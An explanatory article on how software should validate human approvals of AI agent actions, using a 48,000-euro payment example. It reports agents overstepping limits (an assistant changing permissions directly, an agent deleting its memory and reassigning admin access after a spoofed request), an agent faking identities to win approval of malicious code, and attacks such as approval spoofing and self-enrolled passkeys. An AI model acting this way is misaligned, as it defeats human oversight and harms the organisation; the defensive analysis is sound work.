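# Validating human approval of AI agent actions: reviewer identity, authority, justification and scope

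## What a valid approval has to prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice, and other software carries them out. Many agents stop before a consequential action and wait for a person to agree to it, a step security researchers call runtime approval. This puts a human decision before the action only if the software receiving the approval can tell a real decision from something that resembles one. A click reaches that software as a few bytes over a network, so it has to work out who sent them, whether that person had the right to decide, and exactly what they were deciding about.

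*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agent products as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15 of them (71%). In most of the 15, the user decides on single commands or calls. For instance, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests approval for shell commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature requests it for calls to outside services. The user's options vary more across products. Some accept only allow or deny, many add an "always allow" button, and LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the user edit an action's parameters before approving it. The paper draws on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so the 71% is the share of products that document the feature. It does not measure how often people leave the feature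 switched on, or whether the approvals would survive an attack.

### From proposal to execution

For example, a company might have a purchasing agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The agent asks to pay a supplier 48,000 euros. Three people can approve payments: Ana, a team lead, up to 10,000 euros; Ben, a finance manager, up to 50,000; and Chloe, a director, up to 250,000. The payment is well above Ana's limit and just under Ben's.

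The agent's request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function for other software to run and the values to run it with. Here the function makes a bank transfer, and the values are the supplier's account, the amount and the currency. The language model only writes the message, and another program must act on it, so a check can be placed between the two.

The first check is a policy, a set of rules the company wrote in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one sensible order for the rules. Deny rules come first and override everything else, allow rules then let low-risk actions proceed, and a human decides the rest. The risk of an action depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification describes a similar step, in which a policy can allow, warn about,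 deny or escalate an action. The host, the program that runs the agent, enforces the verdict. The specification also provides for failing closed, so an error in the policy step blocks the action.

Deciding how many actions to escalate takes judgement. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent without bounds. It advises pausing high-risk operations before they execute and logging each decision with the time and the reviewer's identity. A 48,000-euro transfer is an easy case, and the company's policy pauses it.

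The paused call becomes an approval request, the record of one proposed action that goes to a reviewer. The reviewer sends back an approval response, which can approve the action, reject it, or approve it with changes. Software called the validator then checks whether the response is valid. The executor, the program that can reach the bank, makes the transfer only after this check.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents a prototype that combines these parts. The agent holds only a session token. It sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate machine, which rewrites the call in a standard form and checks it against the policy. If the policy requires a human, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent an opaque identifier, but no approval code and none of the text the reviewer will see. The reviewer reads and answers the request on a phone, over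 a connection that never passes through the agent. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent sends different values the second time, the gateway refuses to run anything.

In that prototype, one gateway applies the policy, validates approvals and executes actions. Other systems can divide these jobs differently, but the only way to carry out an action must be through the validator. If the purchasing agent also has the bank password, it can bypass the validator and pay the supplier without asking anyone.

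### A login is not an approval

Authentication establishes who someone is, authorisation establishes what they may do, and approval is their decision about one action. When Ben signs in to the finance system, he has authenticated, and the company's rules authorise him to release payments of up to 50,000 euros. He has not yet approved any payment. He may not even know that a request for 48,000 euros exists, and a system that treats his open session as consent will release payments he has never seen.

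*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working deployment that makes the same distinctions, on a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Identity links an agent's actions to a user. Authorisation determines which of those actions the agent may take on its own. For most of the others, including every workflow submission, the agent presents the proposed action and waits for a yes or no.

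An agent working for a verified user can still exceed its authority. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant built to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permission directly. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and the tester had a valid login. If the assistant had been using a shared administrator account, the change could have gone through with a legitimate-looking log entry.

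Vuppala's solution uses each piece of evidence for only one purpose. A sign-in shows who is asking, and the user's confirmation authorises the assistant to file one request. Neither gives the assistant administrator rights. Once the designated approver agrees, a separate service reads the approved account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record and ignores anything the assistant claims. It also checks that the approver still has authority over that dashboard. Separating the evidence this way is sound, but this is one practitioner's design, illustrated with a hypothetical employee, and he reports no measurements of how well it works.

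Standards bodies have not settled how to bind an agent's identity to that of the human who authorises its actions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats identification, authentication and authorisation as separate principles and requests public comment on how to do this.

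### Approval spoofing and the five claims

Approval spoofing means making a system treat an action as approved by an authorised reviewer when no such reviewer approved it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a simple case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues (2026) probed agents for weaknesses. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but neither check established who was answering. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation, and that person did not own the system.

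To rule this out, and to enforce the company's own rules about decisions, a validator has to establish five claims about every approval response.

1. An authorised person answered. The response came from somebody whom the company has named as a reviewer, and not from the agent, a stranger in the chat or a colleague at Ben's unlocked laptop.

2. That person had enough authority. Ana is a genuine reviewer and her login works, but she cannot release 48,000 euros. Real software has missed this check. TYPO3's *ADR-133*, a design record from an open-source content management system, describes a gate that let anyone with the general permission to approve agent runs release a tool reserved for administrators. The tool then ran with the privileges of the run's owner, and nothing compared the approver's rights with what the tool required. The fix makes the approver pass the same check that the execution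 would.

3. The answer concerns this exact action. Ben's yes to 48,000 euros for one bank account must not release 48,000 euros to another account, or the same payment twice. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft and therefore a proposal without the standing of a standard, makes both points design goals: an approval authorises one exact action and nothing else, and it works once.

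4. Any changes stay in scope. If Ben approves but cuts the amount to 40,000 euros, the executor must pay 40,000. If an edit raises the amount to 52,000, the payment is now beyond Ben's limit and needs Chloe. "Always allow" raises the same problem for payments that nobody has proposed yet.

5. Required reasons are present. A company may insist that a reviewer record why they approved, for example when a payment goes to a new supplier. An approval without that record is incomplete, even if it came from Chloe herself.

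The claims are independent, so a validator that checks four of them well can still let the wrong payment through by missing the fifth. A failure doesn't require an attacker. If Ana taps "approve" in good faith and the system pays, it has treated the payment as approved by an authorised reviewer when it wasn't, just as it would if somebody had approved it with Ben's stolen password. A missing reason is a different kind of failure, because Chloe did approve the payment and the defect is in the procedure.

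Spoofing is also different from misleading a real reviewer. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a person to approve malicious code. Had it succeeded, the approval would have been genuine, because a real reviewer with real authority would have agreed to that code. A validator cannot detect this kind of deception, nor can it detect that a reviewer approved without reading. These failures call for better information and a lighter workload for the reviewer, and stricter identity checks will not fix them.

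The boundary is harder to place when the agent writes the text that the reviewer reads. Suppose the agent describes a payment as 4,800 euros, but its tool call pays 48,000. Ben reads the description carefully and approves it. This is spoofing, even though a real reviewer pressed the button, because nobody approved the payment that runs. If trusted software had built the screen from the tool call itself, Ben would have seen 48,000, and approving it would have been his own decision, good or bad.

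### The agent's reach

How reliable an approval is depends heavily on where it happens. Kodathala and colleagues define an agent's reach as every position that the agent controls: its memory and context, the tools it can use and the output it reads, every surface it can read or write (including its chat with the user), the machine it runs on, and any credential stored there. Their threat model assumes that everything within this reach may be compromised and that the agent may be fully hostile, for example because someone slipped instructions into a document it read. The approval must remain reliable even under these conditions.

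They derive a two-part test from this. An attacker must not be able to produce the approval just by compromising the agent, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes.

Both parts come from older security practice. The first comes from multi-factor authentication, where a second proof of identity helps only if someone who steals the first cannot also get the second. If a user types a password and a one-time code into the same fake website, the code adds no protection against the website's owner, who now has both. The second part comes from European payment rules of 2018, which require the code that confirms a remote payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

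In the paper's formal version, a compromised agent must be unable to read or reconstruct an accepted response, compute one without the user, answer the request on a channel it controls, alter the trusted part of what the user sees, use an approval for one action to authorize another, or reuse an approval, whether in the same session or another. An approval method that allows any of these counts as single-factor with respect to the agent. A method passes if, with an honest user and any efficient adversary that controls exactly what the agent can reach, there is only a negligible probability that an action runs without the user's approval, given either directly or through a standing permission with stated limits.

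Several familiar methods fail one or both parts.

| How the reviewer approves | Can a compromised agent produce the approval? | Does the approval commit to the exact action? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "yes" in the agent's own chat | Yes | No |
| Taps a button on a phone, under text the agent wrote | No, the tap happens elsewhere | No, the reviewer agrees to a description |
| Enters a one-time code | Yes, if the agent can read the secret behind it | No, the code would fit any call |
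| Approves a whole run or session on a phone | No | No, the approval can cover other calls |
| Confirms on a phone a screen that trusted software built from the stored call | No | Yes |

Where a credential is kept matters more than its type. A passkey, a cryptographic credential kept on a device, is strong evidence of Ben's approval when it is on his phone, but it isn't independent of the purchasing agent when it is on the machine where the agent runs. A confirmation email has the same problem if the agent reads Ben's inbox.

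An agent could also expand its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without an approval prompt, but always requires one for writes elsewhere in the home directory, because the agent's own configuration is stored there and an unprompted write could change what the agent needs permission for. The IETF draft also guards against the company that runs the approval service by having the reviewer sign with a key that the company does not hold, so the company cannot forge an approval either.

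Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately. Their paper also models only one user approving actions that an agent takes on that user's behalf, so it doesn't cover differences in authority within a company, such as the one between Ana and Ben. Ana could confirm the 48,000-euro payment on her own phone, from an accurate screen, with a signature that no agent could forge. Her approval would pass both parts of the test, but the payment would still need approval from Ben or Chloe.

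## Checking who answered

A response for the 48,000-euro payment reads "approve" and carries Ben's name, but anyone who can send the validator a message can write those words. The validator needs evidence that Ben sent the response, in a form the purchasing agent could not have produced.

The six common kinds of evidence of who answered are, from weakest to strongest, a name or familiar tone in a chat, a signed-in session, a one-time code, a push notification, a passkey, and a biometric check with liveness detection. This ranking is rough, because even a strong method loses much of its value if the agent can access it.

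### Names, voices and faces

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner, and made privileged requests. The agent refused in the channel where the two had already been talking, because it compared Discord user IDs, which stay the same when a display name changes. The same person then opened a new private channel, where the agent relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation, checked nothing else, and began preparing a privileged shutdown. Kodathala and colleagues recount that it then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

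So the agent was able to do the right check but skipped it when a new conversation began. The study suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's system instructions as a partial fix. This would help on Discord, but a language model would still do the check and could skip it again. A few lines of ordinary code that compare two IDs would be more dependable.

Even a perfect ID check only identifies an account, which someone else may be using. In another case from the study, two agents rightly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner. They then asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation, though that account might itself have been compromised. An approval in chat has the same weakness, and the agent also has access to the chat.

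People also accept weak evidence of identity. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in 2024 through fraudulent transfers after a single video call that used deepfakes (synthetic video and audio of real people). Both Microsoft (2026) and Help Net Security's *iProov secures hiring, access, and recovery by verifying the human* (2026) cite the loss in pieces that promote a biometrics product. For a payment, a company can no longer treat a familiar face on a screen as much better evidence of who is speaking than a display name.

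### Sessions and one-time codes

When Ben signs in, the finance system gives his browser a token and treats every later request that carries the token as his. A session therefore proves that somebody presented valid credentials at some point. IETF's *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), another Internet-Draft, contrasts this with evidence that an authorised human is present and approving a specific action now. The draft identifies hijacked sessions, malware and unattended devices as risks of relying on the session alone.

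Agents widen the gap because an agent that operates Ben's browser also has his session. It can press the approve button, and the log will show a click by Ben. Some people also give their agents their login credentials. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted this oversharing in an August blog post. After receiving about 650 emailed responses to its concept paper on agent identity, NIST is now looking for baseline requirements, including a way to distinguish agents from people. Until the finance system can make that distinction, a session is weak evidence that a reviewer who uses an agent gave the approval personally.

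A one-time code is usually a short number that an app on Ben's phone computes from the current time and a secret shared with the server. The server computes the same number and compares the two. A correct code proves that whoever entered it had the secret or got a current code from someone who did. It doesn't prove that Ben entered it, because anyone can use the code until it expires.

Whether the agent can get the code depends on where Ben stores the secret and where he types the digits. The agent could read the secret if Ben kept it in a password manager on the agent's machine. Even if he keeps it on the phone, the agent gets a valid code when he types the digits into its chat.

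### Push notifications and CIBA

A push notification sends a prompt to a phone that the company has registered to Ben, and he taps approve or reject. The tap shows that somebody with access to the phone responded. If the app does not ask for a PIN or a fingerprint, that could be a colleague who picked up the phone while it was unlocked.

The tap is also poor evidence that anyone read the prompt. Gervais reports in *What proof of human presence must mean* that NIST's current authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, no longer accept prompts that ask a user to compare two codes and then approve, because people may approve without comparing them. This problem matters more when an agent can send many prompts in a row.

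Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard protocol for out-of-band approval, in which the person answers over a different channel from the one the request came from. The OpenID Foundation published the final specification in 2021. The client is the program requesting approval, and the backchannel is its direct connection to an authorisation server, with no browser in between. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes how an agent would use CIBA, and the steps for the supplier payment are as follows.

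1. The purchasing agent reaches a sensitive action, the transfer of 48,000 euros.
2. It sends an authorisation request to the authorisation server and specifies the action.
3. The server notifies Ben and asks him to approve or deny the request.
4. Ben reviews the request and decides.
5. The server tells the agent what he decided.
6. The agent makes the payment only if Ben approved it.

The agent can do other work in the meantime, and Ben can answer when it suits him. Auth0, which sells a CIBA service, adds that even a compromised agent cannot carry out a sensitive action without explicit human approval, but this is true only if something other than the agent enforces the sixth step.

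Kodathala and colleagues point out two further limits. First, CIBA grants approval by issuing a bearer token. Anyone who holds the token can use it, and it doesn't carry Ben's signature on the payment details. Second, those details come from the system that made the request. In Auth0's sample code, for example, the application writes the short message the user sees. A company can reduce both problems by having the gateway, rather than the agent, make the CIBA request and keep the token.

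CIBA also does not specify how strongly the server must verify Ben's identity when he answers. The server could accept a tap alone or require a passkey. Auth0 lists push, email and SMS as notification options, on a phone, tablet or desktop. If a company emails the approval link to an inbox the agent can read, it has followed the protocol, but the approval channel is no longer separate from the agent.

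### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The web standard for passkeys is WebAuthn. Gervais notes that its third version became a World Wide Web Consortium Recommendation on 25 August 2026. A passkey approval has four stages.

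1. Enrolment. Ben's phone creates a key pair for the company's approval service. The private key stays with the authenticator, the part of the device that guards keys and signs with them. The service stores the public key in Ben's account.

2. Challenge. When Ben opens an approval request, the service sends his phone a challenge, a value that it has not used before.

3. Signature. Ben confirms on the phone, usually with a fingerprint, his face or a PIN. The authenticator then signs some data of its own together with a hash, a short fingerprint, of what WebAuthn calls the client data. The client data includes the challenge and the origin, which is the web address of the page that asked for the signature.

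4. Verification. The service checks the signature against Ben's public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the origin is its own address, and that the authenticator reported the kind of confirmation the company requires.

Verification took a median of 3.4 milliseconds in Kodathala and colleagues' prototype, excluding network time and the time Ben needs to decide. Their challenge also commits to the payment details, so one signature covers both Ben's identity and the action.

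A valid signature proves that Ben's private key was used to sign this challenge. Someone who had recorded all his earlier signatures could not produce a new one. A fake website gains little by asking Ben for a signature, because the signature would contain the wrong origin, whereas a one-time code contains no origin at all.

The signature does not prove that Ben was holding the phone, since someone else may know his PIN. It also does not prove what was on the screen. An authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, so Ben has to rely on the page that requested the signature.

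The purchasing agent can't access a passkey stored only on Ben's phone, but many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account. A passkey Ben created on his phone may therefore also be on his laptop, where an agent may be running. For large payments, a company can require a passkey that never leaves the device that created it.

Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, makes a stronger objection. Biometric Update quotes him as saying that a passkey alone gives no way of knowing whether a human or an agent gave the authorisation. This is true if the agent can operate the passkey, but it is too broad as a general claim, because an agent on a separate server cannot provide Ben's fingerprint on his phone. Forrest's company also sells the biometric check he recommends adding. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls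 to AI agent workflows*, however, describes a product that does rely on passkeys. Hypr's AgentPass sends sensitive operations to the agent's human supervisor, who authorises them with a passkey.

### Presence, verification and intent

WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification, though product descriptions often treat them as the same. User presence means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, password or biometric. If Ben leaves a security key plugged into his laptop, anyone who walks past can touch it to establish user presence, but they would need his PIN to establish user verification.

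Gervais notes that a user verification result does not identify which local factor the person used. A log entry that reads "fingerprint confirmed" is therefore unsupported if the service received only a successful result. An accurate entry would record that Ben's device reported a successful check.

NIST's guidelines also cover authentication intent, which is whether the person meant to authenticate. A face match does not always show this, because a front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use of the device, for example while someone is reading the news. In that situation NIST requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button.

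Even a deliberate login is not consent to a business action. When Ben taps a button and scans his face to open the approvals app, he shows authentication intent, but he hasn't yet seen the supplier's name.

Records should keep the identity check separate from the approval. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, argues that a company that merges the two into one green tick may struggle to reconstruct an incident. Gervais similarly wants systems to state whether they observed an interaction, verified an enrolled user, assessed liveness or obtained confirmation of displayed details. Both pieces are opinion columns and offer no measurements, but their advice is easy to follow because it requires only a few separate fields in a log.

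### Liveness detection

A biometric check compares a new sample, such as an image of Ben's face, with a template that he enrolled earlier. A match shows that the sample resembles the template, but not that Ben is there, because the image could be a recording. Liveness detection looks for evidence that the sample came from a living person at the moment of capture.

A liveness check has to guard against two kinds of fraud. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something false, such as a photograph or a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds false video into the software, bypassing the camera. A European technical specification, CEN TS 18099, describes how to test defences against injection. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, reports that iProov's Dynamic Liveness product passed an independent evaluation at the "High" level.

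Other liveness checks have done worse. According to Biometric Update's *iProov tops 1M daily identity verifications as deepfake threats escalate*, iProov found an iOS injection tool that intercepts video in the operating system and gets past standard checks. It also showed that a common face-swapping tool could evade liveness software. iProov sells protection against such attacks, but its findings still give a buyer reason to ask which attacks a product has withstood and who tested it.

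If the camera and capture software run on a machine that the agent controls, the agent may be able to tamper with the video of Ben's face. A liveness check is strongest on a separate device with a trustworthy path from the camera to the verifier. Even then, it shows only that the right living person took part, not that he agreed to anything.

A face scan also cannot be the only option, because NIST requires a non-biometric alternative wherever biometrics are used for authentication. If that alternative is a password, anyone who wants to avoid the face scan can choose the password. Gervais says the alternative needs controls suited to the same action. For Ben, a passkey with a PIN would be a reasonable alternative.

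### HAPS and Oracle's plans

Two companies have recently tried to connect a biometric check to the approval of an agent's action. On 17 September 2026, iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), an openly licensed procedure for checking that a human approved a specific agent action. The procedure pauses the action, shows the person what the agent wants to do, obtains proof of their presence and approval, and verifies the proof before letting the action proceed. HAPS allows a face scan or other forms of proof of presence.

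iProov followed this on 22 October with the first service built on HAPS. It connects to agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agents, and to Cerbos, a product that decides which actions a policy allows. When a Cerbos policy calls for human approval, Cerbos holds the action and the service shows it to a named approver. If the person approves and passes a liveness check, iProov issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action.

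The design fits the problem well, but it is at an early stage. iProov describes the specification as experimental, and the October release lists only a partial reference implementation. iProov both wrote the specification and sells the service, and neither announcement gives error rates or an independent test of the approval procedure. Its chief executive, Andrew Bud, is right that agents "will never have faces", but an agent that could inject convincing video would not need one, so his argument depends on how well the service detects injection.

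Oracle's cloud already has a feature, OCI Identity Assurance, that checks faces and identity documents. In an announcement also from October 2026, Oracle says the feature can verify the identity and presence of the person who approves a sensitive action, such as releasing a payment, and that this helps establish that approvals in agent workflows come from a verified person. But the announcement ends with a disclaimer that it outlines general product direction, doesn't commit Oracle to any functionality, and should not guide purchases.

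Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* describes Oracle's agent feature as a plan and says each application would still have to connect the identity check to the requested operation and enforce its own permissions. An auditor who finds the feature in a design should ask to see that connection working.

### Does the second device help?

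Much of the advice so far relies on Ben using his phone. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, the phone contributed nothing measurable.

One study compared two versions of the same gateway. In the first, trusted software built an approval screen from the actual tool call and showed it on the reviewer's phone, where the reviewer approved the call with a passkey. In the second, the same screen appeared on the agent's own host, with no phone and no signature. In scripted attacks against simulated reviewers, some careful and some careless, the two versions gave the same result in 137 of 140 scenario cells. They also matched in every cell of a second set of tests, which used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents.

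All three differences came from one scenario, in which the agent tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. The device did not cause these differences either. The phone version had an "allow similar" button that the host version lacked, and the button helped one kind of simulated reviewer but hurt another.

The result is less surprising given that the experiments let the attacker control the agent but never the host's display. This made the card on the host as trustworthy as the card on the phone. The result might have been different if malicious code could alter the host's screen. The experiments also used a software authenticator in place of the phone's and had no human participants, so the paper leaves open whether people read a card more carefully on a separate device.

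Kodathala and colleagues still favour the phone because code that takes over the agent's host can reach a confirmation made on that host but not one made on the phone, and because a passkey on the phone leaves a signature that an outsider can check later. They say these arguments come from their threat model and proofs, not from attack rates. They recommend using the second device when the host may be compromised or when the company will have to show the approval to someone else. They do not regard it as a replacement for tying the approval to the action or for a card that people can read.

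This seems right, though the second device doesn't have to be a phone. If the purchasing agent runs on a server that Ben never logs in to, his laptop may be separate enough.

### Enrolment, recovery, shared accounts and leavers

A passkey proves that a response came from a key that somebody enrolled under Ben's name. If someone else enrolled it, that person will pass every later check as Ben. The first enrolment is the most vulnerable, because Ben has no earlier key to confirm the new one.

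In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues study, an agent registers its own passkey for a reviewer who has none, then approves its own calls. Their gateway keeps enrolment closed by default, so registering a first passkey requires a one-time token that the reviewer receives through a channel the agent can't reach. They also checked the design with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. The design held under the assumption of closed enrolment, but Tamarin found the attack when they removed that assumption.

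However, if the company emails the one-time token to an inbox that the agent reads, the agent can enrol before Ben does. Handing Ben the token in person avoids this. Oracle's Identity Assurance offers a remote alternative by comparing a face scan with a government-issued identity document. This links the key to a real person, but somebody still has to confirm that this person is the Ben who may approve payments.

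Account recovery raises the same problem. Suppose Ben loses his phone and calls the help desk. The payments are now only as secure as the proof of identity the help desk accepts, however strong the lost passkey was. Microsoft links Scattered Spider, a criminal group that deceived help desks, to more than 120 intrusions and $115 million in ransoms. Help Net Security traces the incident at Jaguar Land Rover, with estimated losses above £1.9 billion, to a single call to an IT help desk.

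Recovery therefore needs a check about as strong as the original enrolment. A company can reduce the inconvenience by restoring access before approval rights. Ben could get his email back the same afternoon but be unable to approve payments until a colleague has verified him in person. In the meantime, Chloe can decide on the 48,000 euros.

Shared accounts also defeat the identity check, though less obviously. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all answer through an account named "finance approvals", a valid response shows that one of them answered, but not which one. The validator then cannot apply their different limits or confirm that two approvals came from two people. Adding a passkey to the shared account does not fix this if all three can use it. Each reviewer needs their own account and key, even if they share a computer.

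Finally, Ben's phone will still produce valid signatures after he leaves the company, so the company has to disable his public key, end his open sessions and remove him from the list of reviewers. It should also reassign any requests waiting for him. A biometric check can't replace these steps, because it would confirm that the approver is Ben, not that he still works there. If he has only lost his phone, the company can disable that phone's key and keep his account.

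### Ben's answer

The company accepts only passkey responses for payments of this size. Ben enrolled his phone in person when he joined, and the private key cannot leave it. The gateway sends him the request for 48,000 euros. He reads it on the phone, taps "approve" and unlocks the passkey with his fingerprint.

The validator first looks up the key and finds that it belongs to Ben's account, that the company has not disabled it, and that Ben is still a reviewer. It then checks that the signed challenge is the one the gateway issued for this request and that no earlier response has used it. It also confirms that the origin is the approval service's address, that the signature matches Ben's public key, and that the phone reports user verification.

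The validator can now record that Ben's enrolled phone answered this request after a successful local check. This is slightly weaker than recording that Ben answered, because someone with both his phone and his PIN would have left the same evidence. The company could reduce that risk with a liveness check, though this would slow approval, and it might decide to do so for payments the size of Chloe's.

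If any of these checks had failed, the payment would have stayed on hold. If Ben then wrote from his work email to say that he did approve it, the validator should not accept the email as approval. Otherwise, anyone who could get into his inbox could approve payments without his phone.

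## Checking that the reviewer has enough authority

The validator has established that the response to the request for 48,000 euros came from Ben's enrolled phone, but it still has to check that Ben is allowed to approve this payment. That depends on his job, the payment, and who wanted it made. The validator has to look up almost all of this information outside the response.

### Roles and inheritance

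Most companies record authority through role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to jobs and then assigns people to those jobs. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) set out the original NIST model, in which a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it works on. The model uses transactions because file permissions can't distinguish between some jobs. For example, a bank teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor records corrections, but both need to read and write the same fields in the same files. Similarly, permission to use the payments system doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben.

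The model has three basic rules.

1. A person can run a transaction only if they have an active role.
2. That role must be one the organisation has authorised for that person.
3. The transaction must be one the organisation has authorised for that role.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that the rules are worded as "only if", so an organisation can add further restrictions. Having the right role is therefore necessary but may not be enough. For example, a trainee might have the role of supervisor but be allowed to run only some of a supervisor's transactions.

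Roles can also contain other roles. In the paper's hospital example, an intern can do everything a healer can, and a doctor can do everything an intern can, so the administrator doesn't have to list the shared permissions three times. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) divided RBAC into four cumulative levels: flat, hierarchical, constrained and symmetric.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the hierarchy of roles. Role A is senior to role B only if A has every permission that B has and every member of A is also a member of B. This is a partial order, so some pairs of roles may have no ranking.

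### Why "manager or above" fails

A validator that requires "a manager or above" ranks everyone on a single scale. This seems to work for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because their payment limits can be ranked that way, but it fails once other departments are involved. The head of human resources may have the same grade as Chloe but no authority over supplier payments.

Expertise can't be ranked this way either. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, doctors can prescribe drugs, while pharmacists can only dispense them. Grades are also little help in determining how much someone can approve, since the company might call both Ana and Ben managers but give them different limits. And authority can depend on the resource, so Ben might be able to pay suppliers from the operating account but not use the payroll account.

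*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commercial property worth 8.2 million dollars. The insurer's rules require a senior underwriter to approve cover of that size, but a junior underwriter approves it instead. The approval passes a check on tool access because the junior underwriter has access to the tool. But the junior underwriter lacks what the paper calls business standing, the right to make this decision about this case. The example is invented, but TYPO3's approval gate had the same defect in real software.

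### The role sufficiency rule

Role sufficiency tests whether the reviewer's role and limits cover this action at this moment. An approval passes only if all five of these conditions hold.

1. Role: the reviewer has a role that may approve this type of action.
2. Domain: that role covers the department, account or other resource involved, and any expertise the action calls for.
3. Limit: the amount, together with earlier amounts that count towards the same total, is within the reviewer's limit.
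4. Conflict of interest: the reviewer did not request the action and does not stand to gain from it.
5. Time: the role is in force now, and so is any delegation the reviewer relies on.

This is how the rule works for the supplier payment.

| Condition | Ana | Ben | Chloe, if she requested the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Limit for 48,000 euros | Fail (10,000) | Pass (50,000) | Pass (250,000) |
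| Conflict of interest | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the approval count? | No | Yes | No |

Chloe's higher limit does not make up for her conflict of interest, which works like a deny rule in the company's policy. If the company has not assigned an action type to any role, actions of that type should wait until someone assigns it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a system that checks agents' actions with strict rules of this kind.

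The system allowed no action it should have stopped in 60,000 synthetic test cases. But in a separate test on 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian regulation, fixed-rule systems were conservative and agreed with two human annotators less than a language model did. Strict rules can therefore send people more work than they think necessary.

If Chloe requests the 48,000 euros, Ben can approve the payment even though he is junior to her. The rule can't detect whether he felt free to refuse. If she requests 80,000 euros, none of the three can approve the payment, so the validator should hold it. The company should appoint a second director in advance for such cases, because otherwise someone will be tempted to make an exception when a supplier is waiting.

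The validator must read roles and limits from an authoritative directory, the company's own record of who holds which role. If a response contains "role: director", the validator should ignore it. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) requires the party relying on an approval to get the rules and the list of approvers from an authenticated source outside the approval. A real reviewer's valid signature doesn't count if the reviewer isn't on the list for that action. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, but the requirement is sensible for any design.

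The directory must also be outside the agent's control. A purchasing agent that can edit group memberships could give Ana a finance manager's role, and the validator would then accept approvals she has no authority to give. A copy of the directory that updates only overnight can also be out of date, still showing a role that the company removed that morning.

An auditor will want a list of everyone who can approve supplier payments, including people who inherit that permission from a junior role. Not all access control software can produce one. Ferraiolo and colleagues considered the ability to look up which roles have a given permission highly desirable, but left it out of their mandatory core because many well-accepted products of the time didn't offer it.

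### Limits and running totals

Suppose the agent prepares five payments of 9,800 euros to the same supplier in one week. Each payment is within Ana's limit, so she can approve all five. Together they come to 49,000 euros, nearly five times what the company meant her to release. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the supplier may send an invoice for each delivery, or the agent may pay a large invoice in instalments.

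To prevent this, the validator has to compare the limit with a running total rather than a single payment. Suppose the company applies its limits to all payments to one supplier over any 30 days. Ana can approve the first payment of 9,800 euros. The second would bring the total to 19,600, so it goes to Ben. He can approve payments up to the fifth, which brings the total to 49,000. A sixth would bring it to 58,800 and would need Chloe's approval.

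The total should be kept per supplier, not per reviewer. If Ana and another team lead had separate totals, each could approve 9,800 euros to the same supplier without either total showing a problem. Counting by bank account is also safer than counting by name, because one supplier may appear in the records twice. A rolling 30-day period works better than a calendar month, which would put a payment on the 31st and another on the 1st into different totals.

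The validator should add a payment to the running total when it accepts the approval, without waiting for the bank to execute it, and subtract the amount if the payment is cancelled. It also has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two approvals that arrive together could both pass against the old total.

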